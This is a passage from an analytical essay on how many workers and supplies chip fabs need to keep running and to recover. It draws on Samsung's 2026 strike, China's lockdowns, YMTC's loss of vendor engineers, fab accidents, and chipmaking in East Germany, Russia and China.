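Stockpiles of quartz and cobalt could replace these workers for a long time. The fleet of a million accelerators from the first section needs about 15,000 processor wafers a year. If its memory takes four times as many, the total is 75,000 wafers a year, which would use 3.75 tonnes of quartz and at most 75 kilograms of cobalt. A twenty-year stockpile would be 75 tonnes of quartz, enough to fill three lorries, and at most 1.5 tonnes of cobalt. People would still have to fuse the quartz into crucibles and prepare the cobalt for the deposition tools.

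After that, it would need a quartz purification plant. The earlier count of 32 plants included a crucible plant but not one to purify the quartz used in the crucibles, so the minimum rises to 33, plus the mines.

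## Fabs with workers missing: strikes, lockdowns and withdrawn engineers

A fab can store helium and quartz but not labour, so absent workers should affect output much sooner than missing deliveries. In May 2026 Samsung gave one of the few official figures for the minimum staff its chip plants need. It told its unions that 7,087 employees, about 9 percent of the 78,064 in its Korean chip division, would have to report for work every day during a planned 18-day strike. The unions called off the strike at the last minute, so nobody found out whether the plants needed more or fewer people than that.

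### The 7,087 essential workers

Samsung's unions called a strike over bonuses from 21 May to 7 June and expected more than 50,000 members to join. AI demand had pushed the company's profits to a record, and the unions wanted 15 percent of operating profit paid to staff, with no cap on individual bonuses.

On 16 April Samsung had asked the Suwon District Court to limit what the strikers could do. Korean law doesn't allow a strike to interrupt facilities that protect life and safety, or work that prevents damage to equipment or spoilage of materials. Samsung argued that meeting these requirements took about 7,000 people, and the union replied that the number had no basis, according to The Financial News' *Industrial Protection vs. Labor Rights* (2026).

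Samsung sent the union the exact figure on 19 May. The Financial News' *Samsung Electronics tells union that 7,087 essential workers would be needed* (2026) gives this breakdown:

| Duty | Workers per day |
|---|---|
| Safety, including fire prevention, disaster response and a data centre team | 2,396 |
| Protecting equipment and wafers: memory | 2,454 |
| Protecting equipment and wafers: foundry (chips made for other companies) | 1,109 |
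| Protecting equipment and wafers: semiconductor research centre | 566 |
| Protecting equipment and wafers: System LSI (chip design) | 162 |
| Protecting equipment and wafers: not itemised | 400 |
| Total | 7,087 |

The list goes by division, not by plant. Samsung's main Korean production lines are at Giheung, Hwaseong and Pyeongtaek, all south of Seoul.

Protecting wafers takes so many people because an unfinished wafer can't be left indefinitely. After some steps its surface begins to react with the air, and if the next step comes too late the wafer is scrap. Some of the people on the list would therefore have kept processing wafers, work that is hard to distinguish from ordinary production.

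The figure is also a daily requirement. If everyone worked five days a week, filling 7,087 places every day would take about 9,900 people, or 13 percent of the division. If those places were spread evenly over three shifts, about 2,400 people would be at work at any one time. Contractors on Samsung's sites would be additional. But a company that only wanted to keep its existing lines safe could close its research lines in an orderly way and do without most of the 566 people there.

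### What the court decided

The court ruled on 18 May and accepted most of Samsung's case. It found that the disaster-prevention, exhaust and drainage systems were safety facilities, and that preventing wafer spoilage was protected work. It ordered that both continue with the usual staffing, hours and care. Each union would owe Samsung 100 million won (about $66,000) for every day it broke the order, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Court Partially Grants Samsung Electronics' Injunction to Prohibit Industrial Action*.

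The judges didn't specify how many people had to work. They defined usual staffing as the level on ordinary weekdays or on weekends and holidays, and each side interpreted this in its own favour. The union concluded that weekend staffing would be enough throughout the strike, so fewer than 7,000 people would have to work, according to Kim's *‘Maintain normal levels’ in court ruling* (2026). Samsung told its employees that the order meant weekday staffing on weekdays and weekend staffing at weekends, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Labor and Management Clash Over Court Injunction Interpretation* (2026).

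Samsung's reading seems more natural, and a lawyer quoted in The Financial News' *Although Samsung Electronics Won the Ruling, the Fire Still Smolders* (2026) thought the union had misread the ruling. But the union still makes a good point about how many people a fab needs. Toxic gases are just as dangerous on a Sunday, and wafers spoil just as quickly, so if the plants are safe every weekend with fewer people, some weekday staff aren't essential day to day. They may still be essential over 18 days, because some inspections and repairs that can wait until Monday can't wait three weeks.

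Samsung had reason to overstate how many workers it needed, and the union had reason to understate it, because employees on Samsung's list couldn't strike. A long list also protected Samsung if there was an accident. The union asked Samsung to fill the list with non-members first. A former judge told The Financial News that the union would be responsible if Samsung asked for 7,000 people, the union supplied 6,900 and an accident followed. That risk gave the union a reason to be careful, but not to propose a high number.

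The union, which gained from making the damage look large, warned that a strike at Samsung could cost up to 30 trillion won. The prime minister, who was considering emergency powers to stop the strike, put the figure at up to 100 trillion won ($66 billion), as reported in Associated Press' *Samsung’s union puts off strike after reaching last-minute wage deal with management*. Analysts with less at stake expected much smaller losses. According to an estimate in TrendForce's *Samsung Strike Seen Contained on Revenue Impact* (2026), a 5 percent slowdown in memory production would reduce revenue by under 1 trillion won for the quarter. These estimates differ by a factor of 100 mainly because the highest assumes that the lines stop completely.

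A complete stop would have been unlikely even with a large turnout. If 50,000 people from the chip division had walked out, 28,000 would have remained, four times as many as Samsung's list required, though not all of them would have had the right skills. TrendForce reported that even 30,000 to 40,000 strikers would be hard to replace.

### The night shift of 23 April

The best evidence of how absent workers affect output comes from the night of 23 April 2026, when many workers who had attended the union's rally at Pyeongtaek skipped the shift from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. Output fell by 18.4 percent on the memory lines and 58.1 percent on the foundry lines.

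The Asia Business Daily's *Memory Line Production Output Drops by 18%* reports that the falls in output ranged from 3.2 percent on one memory line at Pyeongtaek to 74.3 percent on a foundry line at Giheung. The article attributes the difference to the kind of work. A memory line makes huge numbers of a few standard products and is highly automated once production is stable. A foundry line may make hundreds of products for different customers at once, and skilled staff have to step in at many points. AI accelerators need both kinds of line.

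These percentages have several limitations. The union supplied them and Samsung declined to comment, according to *Samsung's chip output drops overnight as workers protest over pay* (Jin, 2026). Nobody published how many people were missing from each line, so we can't calculate the output lost per absent worker. The figures also count wafer transfers (movements of wafers within the fab), according to All About Industries' *Dispute Over Bonus Payments Leads to General Strike at Samsung*. A fab can make up some delayed movements the next day, unless the delay left its busiest machines idle.

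The total loss was small. An 18.4 percent drop over eight hours is about an hour and a half of memory production, and a 58.1 percent drop is a little over four and a half hours of foundry production. But if the foundry lines had lost 58 percent on every shift for 18 days, they would have lost more than ten days of output.

### Slowing down before a strike

Samsung began cutting production on 14 May, before the strike. It used what the industry calls a warm-down, in which a fab takes in fewer new wafers and gradually slows its tools. A sudden stop can upset the temperature and pressure inside the tools and ruin the wafers in them, according to TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Begins Preemptive Strike Measures on May 14* (2026). Samsung cut the intake of new wafers by about 30 percent on some lines, according to The Financial News' *Supply Chain Risks Emerge, Raising Anxiety Among Global Clients*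 (2026).

Workers at Pyeongtaek also began taking about 15,000 wafer carriers off the automated transport system, in case the system stopped with the wafers trapped inside. According to The Asia Business Daily's *We Can't Just Let Them Be Damaged Inside*, the carriers held roughly 360,000 wafers. That is nearly twice the number of unfinished wafers in the example fab from the first section, which starts 50,000 wafers a month.

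Samsung's managers and the union reached a tentative deal on the evening of 20 May, about 90 minutes before the strike was due to begin, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung strike averted as labor, management reach tentative deal*. A week later, nearly 74 percent of the 62,616 members who voted approved it, according to Reuters' *Samsung's unionised workers in South Korea approve pay deal* (2026).

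The preparations probably reduced output somewhat. A 30 percent cut for a week equals about two days of new wafer starts on the affected lines, but no loss is visible in the company's results. Samsung Electronics (2026) reported record second-quarter shipments of both DRAM, the working memory that HBM is made from, and NAND flash, which stores data when the power is off. DRAM shipments exceeded the company's forecast. Starting fewer wafers in May would have reduced shipments only in August or later, but Samsung expected further growth in the third quarter too.

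The disruption from an actual strike would have lasted longer than 18 days. Press estimates of the time needed to restart and stabilise the lines ranged from two weeks to more than a month. If a plant stops completely, the number of people needed to restart it also matters, and that number is surely higher than the number needed to keep it safe.

### The strike of 2024

Samsung's workers had gone on strike once before, in July 2024, and the company lost little or no output. The union counted 6,540 strikers on the first day, more than 5,000 of them in equipment, manufacturing and process jobs, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics Union Aiming for 'Production Disruption' Becomes a Variable*. The chip division had about 70,000 employees at the time, so 7 percent or slightly more of its staff were absent.

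The strike lasted 25 days, but most strikers weren't away for all of them. Many took annual leave or attended rallies on particular days, and members gradually returned to work as they lost pay, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'Real Strike' Looms as Samsung Union Grows More Hardline*. After three weeks, Samsung told investors it had no problems with production volume. The union said it had seen clear disruption, but gave no figures that could be checked.

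TrendForce agreed with Samsung, arguing that automated fabs need few people to run. TrendForce (2024) had made the same argument about a one-day protest a month earlier, but also noted that the protesters were mostly office staff and that the protest fell next to a public holiday. Automation is probably only part of the explanation for July too. Samsung had time to prepare, other employees could cover for the strikers, and the memory market was only just recovering from a slump, so inventory would easily have masked a small shortfall.

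Together with the night in April 2026, this suggests that a fab can lose about a twentieth of its workers for a few weeks with little effect, but a foundry can lose half its output overnight when enough workers leave at once. The share of workers that must be absent before output begins to drop is unknown.

### Living in the fab during lockdowns

During Covid lockdowns in China, most fab workers were willing to come in but couldn't travel freely between home and work. Fabs responded with what the authorities called closed-loop operation, in which employees took regular Covid tests and slept at or near the plant instead of going home.

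Wuhan was the first city to lock down, from 23 January to 8 April 2020. Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), China's main maker of flash memory, kept its fab there running, with exemptions from the travel restrictions for its staff. Five days after the lockdown ended, it announced a new flash chip with 128 layers of memory cells, so its engineers can't have fallen far behind. YMTC was still increasing production, so it is hard to say how much more it would have produced without the lockdown.

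The lockdown in Xi'an lasted about a month, from late December 2021. Samsung has two fabs in the city, which at the time had about 15 percent of the world's flash memory capacity. Samsung said it would temporarily adjust operations at the fabs to protect its employees, but didn't say by how much. Operations returned to normal in late January. Micron, an American memory maker that assembles and tests chips in Xi'an, had fewer people on site and warned that some deliveries might be late.

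Shanghai's lockdown lasted about two months, from the end of March to the beginning of June 2022. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, used 97.1 percent of its capacity in the second quarter, down from 100.4 percent in the first, and its revenue rose slightly. SMIC also has fabs in other cities, so the drop at its Shanghai fabs may have been several times larger. Hua Hong is a better test of the lockdown's effect because three of its four fabs were in Shanghai. It reported record revenue of $621 million for the quarter.

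It isn't clear how many workers in Shanghai worked twelve-hour shifts, which cut the crew for a round-the-clock post from five people to two. If many did, a fab can run for two months with well under half its usual shift staff, as long as those who stay have all the necessary skills between them. They also need beds, meals and medical care, and the people who provide these offset part of the reduction in cleanroom staff.

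During the lockdowns, lorries with special permits still delivered gases and chemicals to fabs, power stations and waterworks kept operating, and the rest of the world kept making spare parts. The lockdowns therefore tested only whether fabs could keep running in the short term.

### When the toolmakers' engineers left

Strikes and lockdowns end within weeks, before a fab needs much help from the companies that built its tools. YMTC's experience since October 2022 covers a much longer period. Toolmakers usually station engineers at their customers' fabs to install machines, repair them and keep them within tolerance. Chipmakers' headcounts don't include these engineers.

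On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted exports of chipmaking equipment to China. It also required American citizens, residents and companies to get a licence before supporting Chinese fabs that made advanced chips, including flash memory with 128 or more layers. Within days Lam Research and KLA withdrew their staff from YMTC. They stopped installing tools there and servicing the ones they had already installed. ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China, but most of its service engineers weren't American. Samsung and SK hynix, which also have fabs in China, quickly received one-year exemptions.

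In December the United States put YMTC on a trade blacklist. The company delayed its expansion but kept producing chips, although some analysts had expected it to leave the market for advanced flash memory by 2024. In early 2025 the analysis firm TechInsights took apart a consumer storage drive and found a YMTC chip with about 270 working layers, more than twice the threshold in the 2022 rules. YMTC had therefore kept its tools running for more than two years and improved its process.

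YMTC publishes little about who maintains its machines. Its own engineers seem to have taken over much of the work, with help from Chinese toolmakers and independent service firms, some of which also supply parts. State-backed investors put about $7 billion into the company after the restrictions, so it could afford this. YMTC was able to replace the American engineers, but it had a large domestic equipment industry to draw on.

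Another Chinese memory maker, Fujian Jinhua, did much worse. The United States cut it off from American suppliers in October 2018, when it was still installing tools and had barely begun trial production. The American engineers left, and within months work had reportedly stopped. Jinhua had almost no production experience, whereas YMTC had several years of it when it lost its service engineers. Much of what a service engineer knows is tacit, and a chipmaker's staff can learn it only by working on running machines.

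It is still unclear how long an advanced tool can last without any vendor service. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that the Dutch government planned to limit ASML's servicing of machines in China, and that some machines might stop working as early as 2025 without servicing. ASML continued to service machines there in 2025, so that prediction wasn't tested.

Even a low failure rate adds up over a few years. Suppose that each month 1 percent of a fab's working tools develop a fault only the vendor can repair. After a year 11 percent would be out of action, and after three years 30 percent. Technicians could slow the decline by taking parts from broken machines to repair others. But the fab would stop as soon as it lost its last machine of any essential kind, even if most others still worked. YMTC avoided this partly by buying new Chinese tools, and it could still buy many of the materials it needed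 from suppliers in Japan and Europe.

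## How fabs recover from power cuts, earthquakes and fires

A damaged fab can need more people than a working one. After the 2011 earthquake in Japan, over 2,500 people a day from other companies helped repair a chip plant at Naka, north-east of Tokyo. That is more than the 2,000 people TSMC expects to employ at each of its Arizona fabs. Strikes and lockdowns don't show how many people repairs can require, because they keep staff away but leave the machines intact.

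### Why a short interruption costs weeks of output

When the power fails, every tool stops partway through its step. An etcher leaves a trench half cut, and a furnace starts to cool before the film on its wafers has finished growing. Vacuum pumps stop, so air and moisture leak into chambers that should be nearly empty. The fans that push cleanroom air through filters stop too, so particles settle on tools and wafers. Engineers can repeat some steps, but they can't put back material that an etcher has removed unevenly.

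Even an extremely short power interruption can reduce a fab's output. In December 2010, the voltage at a Toshiba flash memory fab dipped for about 0.07 seconds. The plant was back at full operation in two days, but its production for the quarter fell by 20 percent, or about 18 days' worth, according to Gwern's essay *Slowing Moore's Law*.

The difference comes from ruined wafers. If a fab stops for T days, wafers normally spend C days inside it, and the accident ruins a share s of the unfinished ones, then

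days of output lost = T + sC

If a two-day stop ruins about 18 percent of the wafers in a fab with a 90-day cycle time, the fab loses 18 days of output. It can make up part of this later, because its tools have fewer wafers to process for a while. A power cut at Toshiba's Iwate plant in September 2022 had a similar but smaller effect. Toshiba expected to resume full production after six days but to lose up to ten days of output, according to its *Impact of Power Outage on Operations at Japan Semiconductor’s Iwate Operations* (2022).

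### Restarting a cold fab

The Dutch chipmaker NXP lost power, gas and water at its two fabs in Austin, Texas, during a winter storm in February 2021, and has described the restart in some detail. It had only hours to idle the fabs. For planned maintenance, idling one of them takes about a week, and restarting it takes two more.

About 20 people stayed around the clock at each of NXP's two shut-down fabs in Austin, some sleeping on cots, to watch over the chemical tanks, gases and safety systems. Together they made up about 1 percent of NXP's roughly 4,000 Austin employees. Samsung's list of essential workers for the 2026 strike covered 9 percent of its chip division, but those workers also had to keep unfinished wafers from spoiling.

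The caretakers couldn't keep the buildings warm. Copper pipes burst in the air handlers, which NXP had expected to last as long as the fab itself. Workers had to cut out the broken units, open the roof and use a crane to move units weighing about 450 kilograms through the hole, with less than 30 centimetres to spare.

Once the utilities returned in late February, NXP spent several days stabilising the heating, cooling and safety systems and testing the air for dangerous gases. More staff went back into the cleanrooms on 27 February. They then had to power up just under 1,000 tools in each fab and requalify them, or prove that each still worked to its old standard. Technicians checked each tool for damage and measured the particles in it, and a single particle could set off a long search for its source. Powering up the tools took many days, and getting them ready for production took several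 more. Other staff inspected the tens of thousands of unfinished wafers. NXP could start running products for customers only after this work was done.

How long recovery takes depends largely on the number of technicians. If requalifying a tool takes two people three days (a guess), 1,000 tools take 6,000 person-days, or a month for 200 people. A minimum crew with ten technicians would need about 20 months.

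### Five accidents

| Accident | Interruption | Reported loss | Recovery | People brought in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renesas, Naka, March 2011 | Earthquake wrecked two cleanrooms | Nearly three months of production | First production after 12 weeks; shipments due back to normal after 29 | Over 2,500 a day at the peak |
| Kioxia, Yokkaichi, June 2019 | 13-minute power cut | About half a quarter's supply for one of the two partners | Nearly all tools after six weeks | No figure |
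| Samsung, Austin, February 2021 | Four days without power | 71,000 wafers affected | Near normal after five weeks | About 300 in total |
| Renesas, Naka, March 2021 | Fire, out in under six hours | Up to a quarter of unfinished wafers, plus a month of production | First production after 29 days, full after 97 | Around 1,600 a day at the peak |
| TSMC, Taiwan, April 2024 | Earthquake, no power cut | Some wafers; about $90 million | 70 percent of tools within ten hours, all by the third day | No figure |

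Renesas is a Japanese company that makes microcontrollers, the small processors that control engines and brakes. One of the two production lines at its Naka plant made 20 percent of the world's automotive microcontrollers. The 2011 earthquake brought down walls and ceilings at the plant and damaged hundreds of machines, according to *Implications of the Tohoku Earthquake for Toyota's coordination mechanism* (Matsuo, 2015). The cleanrooms were no longer clean, and people could walk into them in street shoes.

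Matsuo credits the outside helpers, who worked day and night, with cutting the time to restart from six months to three. This is probably a little too generous, because the six-month estimate was made on 21 March, only ten days after the earthquake. A week later the company was aiming to restart part of the plant in July (Renesas, 2011), so some of the improvement may have come from a better survey of the damage. By 10 June both lines were in mass production again. Renesas had also moved its target for normal shipments forward by a month, to the end of September (Renesas, 2011).

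The 2021 fire at Naka was much smaller. It began in a copper plating machine and burned 11 tools, 2 percent of those in the building, and 600 square metres, about 5 percent of the cleanroom on that floor, according to Renesas' *UPDATE 3* (2021). Production also stopped on the undamaged floor above, because wafers had to pass through both floors. Soot and damage to the air conditioning and water supply were a bigger problem than the burnt tools. Renesas' *UPDATE 4* (2021) raised the number of affected tools to 23 but reported that about three-quarters of the unfinished wafers could still become products. The company had hoped to reach full capacity by the end of May but reached it on 24 June, according to Renesas' *UPDATE 10* (2021).

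Kioxia, then called Toshiba Memory, shared its Yokkaichi site with the American company Western Digital. The power cut there affected all five fabs, according to TrendForce's *Toshiba Recovering Slower Than Expected from the Power Outage* (2019). Western Digital (2019) expected to lose about 6 exabytes of flash memory (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). According to Shilov's *Western Digital* (2019), that was around half the company's quarterly supply, and the accident would cost it at least $315 million. The power cut reduced Toshiba Memory's operating income by 34.4 billion yen, about $320 million, in the first quarter alone, according to its *First Quarter of FY2019 (Three months ended June 30, 2019) Financial Results* (2019). That sum covers ruined wafers and the fixed costs of idle machines.

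TrendForce thought Yokkaichi was recovering more slowly than a leading-edge plant should. But flash memory was in oversupply at the time, so the owners had less reason than usual to hurry. Six weeks may therefore be longer than the repairs required.

Samsung had time to prepare in Austin because the utilities announced the cuts in advance, ChannelNews' *Texas Power and Water Outages Cost Samsung Over $347 Million* reported. Power returned on 20 February, but production didn't get close to normal until the last full week of March, according to KVUE's *Samsung's Austin semiconductor back in action after February freeze*. The shutdown cost the company $270 million to $360 million, according to DCD. An industry representative told KVUE that fabs need "idle power" even when they aren't producing, to protect the wafers and machines and run the safety systems.

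TSMC was the least affected. The 2024 earthquake struck near Hualien, on the other side of Taiwan from its main fabs. TSMC told investors that there was no structural damage and all its EUV machines were unharmed. It had to scrap some wafers but expected to make up most of the lost production by the end of June. The company credited regular drills and long experience of earthquakes, though the fabs' distance from the epicentre must have helped too.

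Toshiba (2025) compares three earthquakes at the company's plants, which makes it a better test of preparation. Iwate took 80 days to recover in 2011, Oita took 36 in 2022 and Kaga took 35 in 2024. In between, the company reinforced its ducts and ceilings, stockpiled parts and built a system that stops tools safely when the first tremors arrive. But the shaking at Iwate was more than twice as strong as at either of the other plants, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the preparations.

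### Repair crews and normal staffing

Austin is the only one of the five where both the size of the repair crew and the normal staffing are public. Samsung sent about 300 staff from the company and its partners to restore the lines, according to Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics' US Austin Plant Resumes Normal Operations After 6-Week Shutdown*. The site normally had roughly 3,000 Samsung employees and thousands of contractors, according to a newspaper report quoted in Baas's *Samsung chip manufacturing in Austin, Texas*. The extra crew therefore equalled about a tenth of Samsung's own staff there, and less if contractors are counted. The local employees presumably did most of the work. Yokkaichi had 6,788 employees in March 2026, according to Kioxia's *Yokkaichi Plant Overview*, but the company's notices about the power cut don't include the size of the repair crew.

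Naka needed far more outsiders than Austin because it had to rebuild its cleanrooms. After the fire, the helpers came from toolmakers, materials suppliers and construction firms, according to Renesas' *UPDATE 5* (2021). Much of the work was cleaning soot off floors, walls and ceilings and replacing air filters, which requires care but not years of training in chipmaking.

A shortage of ordinary tradespeople can still delay a fab's recovery. The earthquake at Kaga came on New Year's Day, when most people were on holiday, and Toshiba struggled to find workers to repair the exhaust ducts. The tools couldn't restart without the ducts, so equipment recovery began only after 21 days, although the plant never lost power or water.

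### Average labour and peak labour

A crew that can run a fab for years may be much too small to rebuild it. If serious faults occur λ times a year on average and each needs R extra worker-years of repair, the average extra labour is λR. That average can be small even if repairs after the worst accident require thousands of people.

Naka stopped a third time in March 2022, after another earthquake. Renesas (2022) had expected full capacity within a week, but failures in some machines delayed it. Three stops in 11 years make λ about 0.27. R has to be a guess, since Renesas gave only peak numbers of helpers:

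- For 2011, an average of 1,500 outsiders a day for 80 days is 120,000 days of work, or 480 worker-years at 250 days a year.
- For the 2021 fire, 1,000 a day for 30 days is 120 worker-years.
- For 2022, 10 worker-years is probably enough.

The average is about 203 worker-years per stop, so

λR = (3/11) × 203 ≈ 55

On average, then, Naka needed 55 extra full-time workers. On the busiest day in 2011 it needed over 2,500, about 45 times as many.

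A smaller crew could do the same work more slowly. If the work can be divided evenly, 500 people could do 480 worker-years of repairs in about a year, while 55 would take nearly nine. Renesas hurried because carmakers were waiting, and Toyota took three months to return to normal production. An operator whose chips last five years could wait a year for a repair, but probably not nine, because other tools would keep failing in the meantime.

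Several fabs could also share a repair crew. In principle, 45 plants like Naka would keep a crew of 2,500 busy all the time, but accidents aren't evenly spaced in time. Matsuo notes that the 2011 earthquake damaged five of Renesas's ten wafer plants at once.

Naka has been unlucky, and most fabs would have a lower λ. Toshiba's account covers four Japanese plants, three of which had a damaging earthquake between 2011 and 2024. That is one per plant every 17 years, which is still too high a rate for a typical fab because Japan has so many earthquakes. But even a low rate adds up to a substantial risk over several decades. If accidents are random and a plant has a serious one every 50 years on average, the chance of at least one in 30 years is 1 − e^(−30/50), or 45 percent.

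### Fabs that never reopened

All five accidents in the table happened at fabs that recovered, so the table makes recovery look easier than it is. Companies have good reason to write about successful repairs, and the fabs that get the most help are those that customers can't do without.

The American chipmaker Freescale also had a fab in the area hit by the 2011 earthquake, in Sendai. It already planned to close the plant later that year, and after the earthquake it decided not to reopen it. Toshiba's Iwate fab recovered in 80 days, but the damage was so bad that the company abandoned an old line for small wafers and concentrated on the newer one. Both the Sendai fab and the old Iwate line could probably have been repaired, but their owners had no good reason to pay for it.

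The recoveries also depended on the rest of the industry still working. After the earthquake, Renesas moved some production to its other plants and to outside manufacturers. One of these, GlobalFoundries, had taken over a former Hitachi fab that some Renesas engineers already knew. If the last fab of its kind stopped, its operators could not move production elsewhere and would have to rely on stocks of finished chips.

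Replacement tools would be even harder to get. Renesas' *UPDATE 6* (2021) reports that the company had secured 17 of the 23 affected tools by the end of April, within six weeks of the fire and during a worldwide chip shortage. The building held about 550 tools, so if each lasted 20 years, it would normally need 27 or 28 new ones a year. A tool industry just big enough to meet that need would have taken about ten months to replace the 23 tools damaged by this small fire, even if no other tools wore out in that time.

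## Chipmaking by isolated countries and in very small plants

In 2021 a student working alone in a garage made simple chips, and in 1988 East Germany, a country of 16 million people, presented its own one-megabit memory chip. Both relied on equipment or materials from elsewhere, and their chips were well behind the best of their time. A plant that makes worse chips can be smaller and simpler, but the same amount of computing takes more chips and much more electricity.

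### East Germany's one-megabit chip

Western governments restricted sales of advanced electronics to communist countries, so East Germany couldn't simply buy the chips its industry needed. In 1977 its leaders learned that the country was up to nine years behind in microelectronics (Marotz 2014, *On the way to world class*). Stokes estimates in *Constructing Socialism* that it spent about 20 billion East German marks on microelectronics research and development from 1981 to 1988. The government budgeted 2.2 billion marks for research on its most advanced chips and 6.4 billion for the plant and equipment to make them between 1987 and 1990.

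Three state-owned groups did most of the work. Robotron built computers, Carl Zeiss made optics and chip tools, and Mikroelektronik made chips. By 1988 they together employed about 21,000 research and development staff, according to Stokes. Many of these people worked on other products, and the figure excludes production workers. The Dresden centre that made the one-megabit chip employed about 3,500 people.

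East Germany's leaders approved the chip in February 1986, and engineers had working samples in less than three years, according to the German weekly Jungle World. Stokes suspects that the prototype Erich Honecker, the country's leader, took to Moscow came from the West. The Dresden centre made only small quantities of the chip. Marotz reports that each one would have cost 100 times as much as Toshiba's version, which had been in mass production for two years.

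East Germany had made around 50,000 of the chips by 1990. If every chip had worked, making them would have taken about 280 wafers, each 125 millimetres across. Together the chips could store 6.5 gigabytes, less than a single HBM stack in a modern accelerator.

The real number of wafers must have been higher, but the yield is unknown. Even an earlier and much simpler chip, the 64-kilobit memory, hadn't reached stable production with acceptable yields by the end of 1987, according to an official report that Stokes quotes. *Out of Sight* (Zatlin, 2008) describes talks in 1985 to buy 50,000 chips of this kind from South Korea at about half the East German production cost. The Korean company agreed to print an East German manufacturer's name on them.

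The one-megabit chip needed 84 types of production equipment. East Germany agreed to develop and make 29 of them, the Soviet Union 33 and other allies seven, according to a government paper in Chronik der Mauer's *Die „Schürer-Mittag-Kontroverse“ im SED-Politbüro, Mai 1988* (1988). That left 15 types with no maker in the Soviet bloc. In 1987 the Soviet Union delivered only 60 percent of the electronic components it had promised, and some of the special equipment it was supposed to provide was unavailable or not good enough.

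Some of the domestic tools were impressive. In 1989 a speaker told the Central Committee of the ruling party, the SED, that Zeiss had begun series production of a lithography machine for one-micrometre (1,000 nm) features (SED 1989). But in early 1988 the chip project had only half the equipment it needed for pilot production, and its leader thought it was 30 percent understaffed.

The secret police, the Stasi, smuggled in some of what was missing. Its science and technology branch had about 400 staff, plus informal agents. Goods under the strictest embargo could cost twice the list price, and smuggling was unreliable. In January 1989 the Stasi reported that one missing implanter was endangering series production. Agents had bought one in the United States and sent it to Argentina, but the plane due to carry it onwards wasn't allowed to take off.

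Countries that copied foreign chips still needed to know how to make them. Stokes cites the economist Joseph Berliner, who pointed out in 1976 that one cannot tell from a finished circuit how it was made. Stokes also thinks the supply of stolen samples made East German industry lazier about its own development.

Stokes argues that East Germany should have concentrated on ordinary chips and used them more widely. That seems right, because the country could make simple chips in bulk. Its two main plants produced about 145 million integrated circuits in 1989. Simple chips also take much less design work. Intel's first microprocessor, from 1971, took nine person-months to develop, and its first 32-bit one, from 1981, took 100 person-years.

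### Russia since 2022

Russia has about nine times East Germany's population, and more than the 100 million people Stross considered the minimum for maintaining modern technology, but its chip industry is about two decades behind the leaders. TrendForce lists two main fabs, Mikron, with processes from 250 down to 65 nm, and Angstrem, which reaches 90 nm. Tom's Hardware's *Russia completes development of 30-year-old outdated lithography tool* gives 90 nm as the limit for both. These figures don't measure how many working chips the fabs produce.

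Both fabs rely on old ASML lithography machines, which Tom's Hardware says are smuggled into Russia. The best home-built alternative on the market prints 350 nm features, which leading chipmakers achieved in the mid-1990s. The Zelenograd Nanotechnology Center (ZNTC) developed it with Planar, a Belarusian company, and finished testing it in December 2024, according to TrendForce. Defence Security Asia's *Russia Breaks Sanctions Wall* reports that the first machine went to a buyer linked to Element Group, a Russian chip company.

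ZNTC plans to start producing a 130 nm lithography machine in 2027, according to www1.ru's *Domestic Lithographer Goes into Production* (2026). It has also finished a machine that draws 150 nm patterns with an electron beam. Frontier India's *Russia Quietly Finishes Its First 150 nm Lithography Machine* explains that this kind of machine is too slow for mass production because it traces the circuit point by point. It could still be useful for making masks or very small batches.

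ZNTC has worked on chipmaking equipment only since 2021, so it seems to have produced its 350 nm machine in about four years. That is much less than the one or two decades a newcomer would probably need for EUV. Older lithography is easier to reproduce, at least for a country that can still buy electronics and parts abroad.

Russia's plans are much more ambitious than its results. TrendForce reports earlier targets of 28 nm chips by 2027 and 14 nm by 2030. A Russian research institute has published plans for its own EUV machines, which would start at 40 nm in 2026 and get below 10 nm by 2037, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia outlines EUV litho chipmaking tool roadmap through 2037*. These dates aren't realistic, because the Russian machines now on sale only reach 350 nm.

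Russia depends on imports for chips more advanced than its own fabs can make. TSMC made Russian-designed processors at 28 and 16 nm but stopped after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Even the military, which presumably gets first choice of domestic chips, uses foreign ones. Researchers found Texas Instruments signal processors made at 40 nm or finer in misfired Russian cruise missiles, according to heise online's *Chip production*.

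### China's AI chips without EUV

China has come much further, but with a far larger industry and hundreds of foreign lithography machines that it bought legally. SMIC makes 7 nm chips with deep-ultraviolet machines from ASML. A single exposure can't print the finest layers, so SMIC splits each of those patterns into several exposures, with extra etching and deposition in between. This avoids extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses the hardest machine, but adds steps and work for each wafer.

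SMIC's best-known AI product is Huawei's Ascend 910C, an accelerator with two large processor chips. In February 2025 the Financial Times reported a yield of nearly 40 percent, twice that of a year earlier. For a chip of about 6.7 square centimetres, the simple yield formula from the first section gives 0.14 fatal defects per square centimetre. This is close to the 0.1 in the earlier example, but the actual density is probably higher, because chips with some faulty parts switched off can still count as good.

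Production figures are much less certain. In June 2025 an American official told Congress that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Three months later Bloomberg reported that the company planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, but that was a target and doesn't show how many SMIC could deliver.

Some of Huawei's AI chips were also foreign-made. TSMC had unknowingly produced probably more than two million Ascend processors for Huawei through another customer, and Huawei had stocks of foreign HBM. China's output therefore shows that 7 nm AI chips can be made without EUV, but not that a country can make them without foreign tools and memory.

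### Minimal Fab, university labs and a garage

Japan's national research institute AIST developed Minimal Fab to make chips in small numbers without a cleanroom. It uses wafers half an inch (12.5 millimetres) across, each with room for about one square centimetre of circuits. Every machine is about 30 centimetres wide and 45 deep, and has its own clean chamber. Wafers travel between machines in sealed capsules, so operators can work in ordinary clothes.

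Universities run more conventional cleanrooms. In the 2000s the University of California, Berkeley, made 350 nm test circuits on 150-millimetre wafers in a laboratory of about 1,000 square metres. It used a lithography machine from the same ASML series that Russian fabs still use. Laboratories like this serve many research projects and rarely try to produce one chip in volume.

In 2021 Sam Zeloof, an American student working in his parents' garage, made a batch of 15 chips with 100 transistors each. At least one worked completely, and at least two others mostly worked. The chips' features were 10 micrometres wide, about the same as in Intel's first microprocessor 50 years earlier.

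| | Minimal Fab | University laboratory | Zeloof's garage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area | 60 machines cover 8 m²; perhaps 50 to 100 m² with aisles | About 1,000 m² at Berkeley | Part of a garage |
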